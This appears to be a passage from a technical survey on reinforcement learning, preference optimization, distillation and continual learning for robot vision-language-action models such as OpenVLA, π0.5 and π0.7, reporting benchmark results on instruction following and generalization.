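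A reward teaches a robot to follow language only if the requested target varies. In *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026), the robot first practises four direction commands, such as "move left", and then commands that name one of eight objects. It earns reward for getting closer to whichever target the instruction specifies, so a policy that always moved left would lose reward on the other three directions.

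Reinforcement learning can also change the instruction instead of the VLA. *VLA Grounder* (2026) trains a separate model in simulation to reword commands for a frozen VLA. A real robot arm with three objects in front of it reached the right one in 26 of 50 trials with the original commands and 38 of 50 with the reworded ones. For example, "pick up the cucumber" became "pick up the green cucumber". The trials ended when the gripper was above the object, so they did not test grasping.

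### More than one instruction for each scene

Preference optimization could teach the difference directly by using the same two attempts twice. Under "pick up the carrot", the attempt that picks up the carrot is preferred. Under "pick up the eggplant", the order is reversed. If d is the difference between the two attempts' log-ratios, the combined TPO loss is

L = −log σ(β·d(carrot)) − log σ(−β·d(eggplant)).

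If neither the policy nor the reference uses the instruction, the two values of d are equal, and the loss can't fall below its starting value of 2 log 2 (about 1.386) until the policy starts using the instruction. Each comparison still has a single instruction and starting state, as TPO requires.

Published tests of such reversed pairs are hard to find. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses a related method. Its VLA generates its next movement and a description of it, and another model scores how well the two match. The best- and worst-scoring outputs become a preference pair. This trains the VLA to match its movements to its own descriptions, but both outputs in a pair come from the same instruction.

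There is more evidence for adding variety to demonstrations. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in a real scene and varied the number of demonstrations of other tasks in the same scene. Across four of those tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one demonstration of each and 22 with two. A few examples made a large difference, but they taught the robot the movements as well as the meaning of the words.

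*CAST* (2025) creates such examples from existing recordings. A vision-language model generates another instruction that would make sense at a given moment, and a simpler policy supplies a short movement to match. The VLA then trains on similar images with different instructions and actions.

Chen, Hou and colleagues instead keep the instruction and change the scene. They mirror or shift the layout of a demonstration, replay the adjusted movement in simulation and train on both versions. On LIBERO-PRO, this raised π0.5's success rate with swapped positions from 36% to 59%. On a real arm with objects in new positions, it raised the number of successful trials from 3 to 35 out of 40, using the same number of demonstrations.

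The two scenes have to look different to the robot. When the researchers mirrored scenes front to back, the main objects stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Rewording instructions doesn't solve the same problem. If a scene is always paired with the request "pick up the carrot", the robot can still learn to ignore the request, even when it is phrased ten ways. Shin (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA*, fine-tuned OpenVLA on 100 recordings with instructions written by a language model. The share of action tokens that exactly matched the recording fell from 6.6% to 5.1%, while the share within five bins rose from 40.8% to 42.5%. Shin didn't run the policy on a robot. The sample instructions, such as "In order to pick up the object, the robot should", also don't say which object to pick up.

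### Learning to move before learning to listen

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes action-expert pretraining, which first trains the action expert without instructions. The researchers argue that the usual approach is more likely to teach the robot to ignore instructions, because an untrained expert learns from scenes that already reveal the task, and its errors also damage the vision-language model's grasp of language.

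APT's first stage freezes the vision-language model while the expert learns which movements are plausible in a scene. The second stage adds new layers that bring in the instruction and continues training on complete examples. Because the expert can already produce plausible movements, the instruction mainly has to select among them.

During training, LangForce compares predictions made with and without the instruction, and rewards internal action representations that help identify the instruction. It raised average success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. When a real robot had to pick up vegetables, the number of successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials.

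Xu, Zhu and colleagues compared both methods with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. The averages below cover the benchmark's four suites. The APT figures are for the version that also trained the vision-language model in the second stage.

| Change | π0.5 | LangForce | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped positions | 21% | 7% | 27% |
| New task | 1% | 21% | 28% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 on new tasks but worse when objects moved, while APT improved on both. However, the π0.5 scores match those on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, so the problem with instructions in that benchmark may have lowered π0.5's new-task score.

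A comparison within APT gives clearer evidence that the pretraining helps. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, adding the first stage raised success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar ones. On a real robot, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials and π0.5 in 36. All of these trials used unfamiliar objects, and some also had new containers or surroundings.

Fang and colleagues put a vision-only policy to a different use, as something to steer away from. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, runs it alongside the ordinary VLA and calculates

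a = a_vision + ω·(a_VLA − a_vision).

When ω is above 1, this amplifies the instruction's effect on the action, much as guidance strengthens the effect of the "positive" label in RECAP. With ω = 1.5, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the LIBERO-CF tasks, up from 13.2%, and did the original task instead in 36.2% of attempts, down from 60.9%.

Training one model to work both with and without instructions, by randomly omitting them, made it worse at following them. On one LIBERO-CF suite, success at the requested task fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with the same kind of guidance.

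## Can gains on single tasks be built into one general model?

Reinforcement fine-tuning usually produces a model specialized for one task. The π*0.6 results on laundry, espresso and boxes came from separately tuned models, so a robot that had to do all three jobs would need several models and a way to switch between them. Each model may also have lost skills it didn't practice during tuning. Most users would prefer one model that performs as well as the specialized ones and keeps its other abilities.

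The main way to combine single-task gains in one general model is distillation, in which specialists generate data and a generalist learns from it by imitation. Each specialist needs a reward only for its own task, and the generalist doesn't need one.

### Specialists as teachers

In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) used online reinforcement learning on a real robot to train a small policy for each narrow task, such as plugging in a USB connector. An operator corrected the robot during practice. Once the policies succeeded reliably, the researchers recorded them performing the tasks and fine-tuned OpenVLA and Octo on the recordings. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of successful human demonstrations.

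OpenVLA performed better after training on data from the specialists than on human demonstrations. It put an object in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials after training on a specialist's data and in 16 after training on human demonstrations. For a VGA connector, it needed 45 recordings from a specialist to reach 100% success, compared with 300 human demonstrations. To find out why, the researchers kept the situations from the human demonstrations but replaced the actions with those a specialist would have chosen. This closed most of the gap on an insertion task, so the advantage came mainly from better actions.

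The generalists also coped better than their teachers with new conditions:

| Test | Specialist | OpenVLA | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar | 20/20 | 19/20 | 4/20 |
| Pick and place, new object and background | 1/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| Four new connectors | 49/80 (best of three) | 73/80 | 50/80 |

In the pick-and-place test, OpenVLA had learned from the specialist's own attempts, so its broad pretraining probably explains its lead over the specialist. The connector test is a less even comparison, because OpenVLA had learned from three specialists, each trained on only one connector. When OpenVLA learned from human demonstrations instead, it did less than half as well on the new connectors.

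A specialist's behavior can also become risky when it is distilled into a generalist. The pick-and-place specialist had learned to work fast and released the object as soon as it cleared the edge of the bowl. The generalists copied this with less precise timing and sometimes dropped the object too early.

Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each VLA for each type of task, then tested it on that task and variations of it. The results therefore don't show whether one model can combine the skills of many specialized copies or keep the skills it had before fine-tuning.

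### Labels for good and bad attempts

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much larger scale with *π0.7*, a model with about 5 billion parameters. It learns from human demonstrations, videos of people, web data and the robot's own attempts, including those π*0.6 made during reinforcement learning. Unlike RLDG, which used only successful recordings, π0.7 also learns from slow, clumsy and failed ones.

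To keep the model from copying the bad attempts, Ai and colleagues add three labels to the prompt:

- speed, which is the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps
- quality, which a person scores from 1 to 5 for the whole episode
- mistake, which a person marks as true or false for each segment.

When the robot acts, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a length at about the 15th percentile of recorded episodes for that task. The researchers sometimes omit the labels during training, which lets them strengthen the labels' effect with the same kind of guidance as in RECAP.

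These labels work much like RECAP's advantage label, except that the speed and quality labels describe the whole episode instead of individual actions. Suppose a shirt comes out of the basket badly tangled and the robot untangles it skilfully. RECAP can label those movements positive, because they make more progress than usual from that starting point. In π0.7's data, the same movements get a slow label because the whole episode is still long. The mistake label is more precise, but someone has to watch the recording to add it. Unlike RECAP, though, π0.7 doesn't need a value function, and it can learn about speed and quality separately.

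### Does the generalist match the specialists?

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with the π*0.6 specialists on simple laundry, diverse laundry, espresso and box building. The single model performed about as well as each specialist, and it completed more tasks per hour in diverse laundry and box building. In its announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence attributes these results to distilling the experience that RECAP training had generated. However, π0.7 also has a memory of recent camera images and a broader training set, so distillation may not explain the whole improvement.

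The researchers also trained one version of π0.7 without the robot's own evaluation attempts and another without the labels. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks, especially in completions per hour. The robot's own experience clearly helped, but the first version's training data excluded attempts by ordinary policies as well as those by the reinforcement-trained specialists, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much of the benefit depended on reinforcement learning.

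A separate experiment using only human data showed that the labels are useful even without data from reinforcement learning. The researchers ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set. Performance kept rising as worse recordings were added if the models were trained with labels, but could fall if they were trained without them.

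### New instructions, appliances and robots

π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 and π0.6 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. It also did better when an instruction contradicted the training data. For example, the recordings of table clearing always showed trash going into the trash bin and dishes into a separate bin, and the robot had to do the reverse.

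For some tasks, π0.7 also needed subgoal images, which a world model generates to show what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These images were critical for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, because the training data only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

Longer unfamiliar tasks were harder. When the only instruction was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made several false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the spoken commands to train a second model to give such commands itself. Across five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with live coaching, without any new teleoperation.

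Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related recordings from the public DROID dataset, so the air fryer wasn't completely new to the model. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, they often can't tell whether a task is unseen.

π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no laundry folding on this robot. It succeeded 80% of the time when given subgoal images. Ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with these arms succeeded 80.6% of the time, so the model roughly matched people's first attempts but may not match what they could do with practice.

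Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, so customers may still want to adapt the model. Physical Intelligence's API beta, announced in October 2026, lets them fine-tune its models on their own data.

### How much credit does reinforcement learning deserve?

The evidence suggests that π0.7's speed and reliability on practised tasks come partly from the robot's own experience, some of it from reinforcement learning. For generalization, there is stronger evidence that broad data helped than that this experience did. π0.7 did much worse on short unseen tasks when the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks was removed than when a random 20% was removed. Subgoal images, generated by a model that learned from web images and video, also improved several of the generalization results.

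Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. For instance, the π*0.6 specialists had practised folding laundry on a smaller robot, and their attempts may have helped π0.7 fold shirts with the industrial arms. But Ai and colleagues tested the version without evaluation attempts only on the four tasks the specialists had practised. A direct test would replace the specialists' attempts with the same number from ordinary policies and measure success on unseen tasks.

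### Learning one task after another

Distillation means training the generalist on old and new data together. If a VLA could be trained on tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones, developers could skip distillation.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple Recipe Works* that gains on single tasks can often be built into one general model. They trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO and LoRA on one LIBERO task at a time, never returning to earlier tasks. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, after training moved on to later tasks. A negative number means the success rate rose.

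| LIBERO suite | Before | After practice in sequence | After practice on all tasks together | Forgetting in sequence | Unpractised tasks, before and after sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 1.0 | 19.6% → 25.4% |
| Long | 83.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% | −2.4 | 83.4% → 86.6% |

Methods designed to prevent forgetting helped little. One of them, which penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, reached only 66.1% on the Spatial suite because it also restricted new learning.

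The low forgetting depended on combining reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large model. When the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the Spatial suite, forgetting rose to 78.7 points. When they kept reinforcement learning but trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, it rose to 40.9. Success on unpractised tasks fell to about 1% and 0%, respectively. A policy with only 12 million parameters had a forgetting score of 11.4, but this understates the damage because the score ignores losses on a task that occur before the policy trains on it. The small policy's average success fell from about 67% to 13%.

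LoRA's role is not fully clear. Hu and colleagues suggest that full training changes a few layers drastically, while LoRA spreads the changes more evenly. Full training also changed the weights about ten times as much in total, so the size of the change may matter too.

Forgetting stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks and with π0 on RoboCasa, where average success rose from 18.9% to 29.5%. However, VLAs that generate continuous actions often needed tighter limits on training, such as a lower LoRA rank. All of these experiments were in simulation.

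In *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (February 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues trained NORA-Long, a VLA that outputs action tokens, with their reward for staying close to demonstrations. In each LIBERO suite, the model learned six tasks together and then four more in sequence, from ten demonstrations each, while reviewing five demonstrations of every earlier task. Forgetting averaged 5.3 points across the four suites, compared with 15.8 for supervised fine-tuning. The improvement was smallest on the Long suite, where forgetting was 12.8 points instead of 17.3. The paper also includes a small real-robot test.

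A real robot arm then learned four tasks in sequence. With the new method, average success on each task just after learning it was 80.0%, and forgetting was 6.1 points. With supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 56.3% and 18.3 points. The new method trained all the model's weights, which had caused severe forgetting in the study by Hu and colleagues. The old demonstrations may explain why the two studies differ, but using them requires storing some data from every task.

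### Training a small module instead

Another way to protect a VLA is to freeze it and train a separate network instead. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0.6 on four tasks that require precision: installing a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger.

They first train a small network to compress π0.6's internal representation into a single vector, the RL token. A second network has to reconstruct the original representation from this vector, which forces it to keep the important information. The researchers then freeze the VLA and the token, and train a small policy and a critic on the robot. The small policy receives the token, the robot's position and the action chunk ã that the VLA proposes. It outputs a revised chunk a and learns by minimizing

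−Q(a) + β·‖a − ã‖²,

where Q is the critic's score. Suppose the score rises by 0.4 for each unit by which one motor command increases. At β = 1, the best change is 0.2, and at β = 4 it is 0.05. A larger β therefore keeps the robot closer to the VLA's proposal.

The small policy takes over only for the hardest part of the task, such as the last few millimetres of an insertion. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, it made this part up to three times faster. Success at installing the screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of the policy's Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. This was partly because it had learned to press and wiggle the connector when the connector caught on the port, which no demonstrator had done.

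This doesn't yet give one general model. Before freezing π0.6, the researchers fine-tuned it on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of each task, so the frozen VLA was already a specialist. Each task also had its own small policy and a fixed instruction. During training, a person had to judge success and decide when the small policy should take over, although the VLA could later learn to make the switch itself. One way to combine these skills would be to train a generalist on the small policies' attempts, as RLDG does with its specialists.
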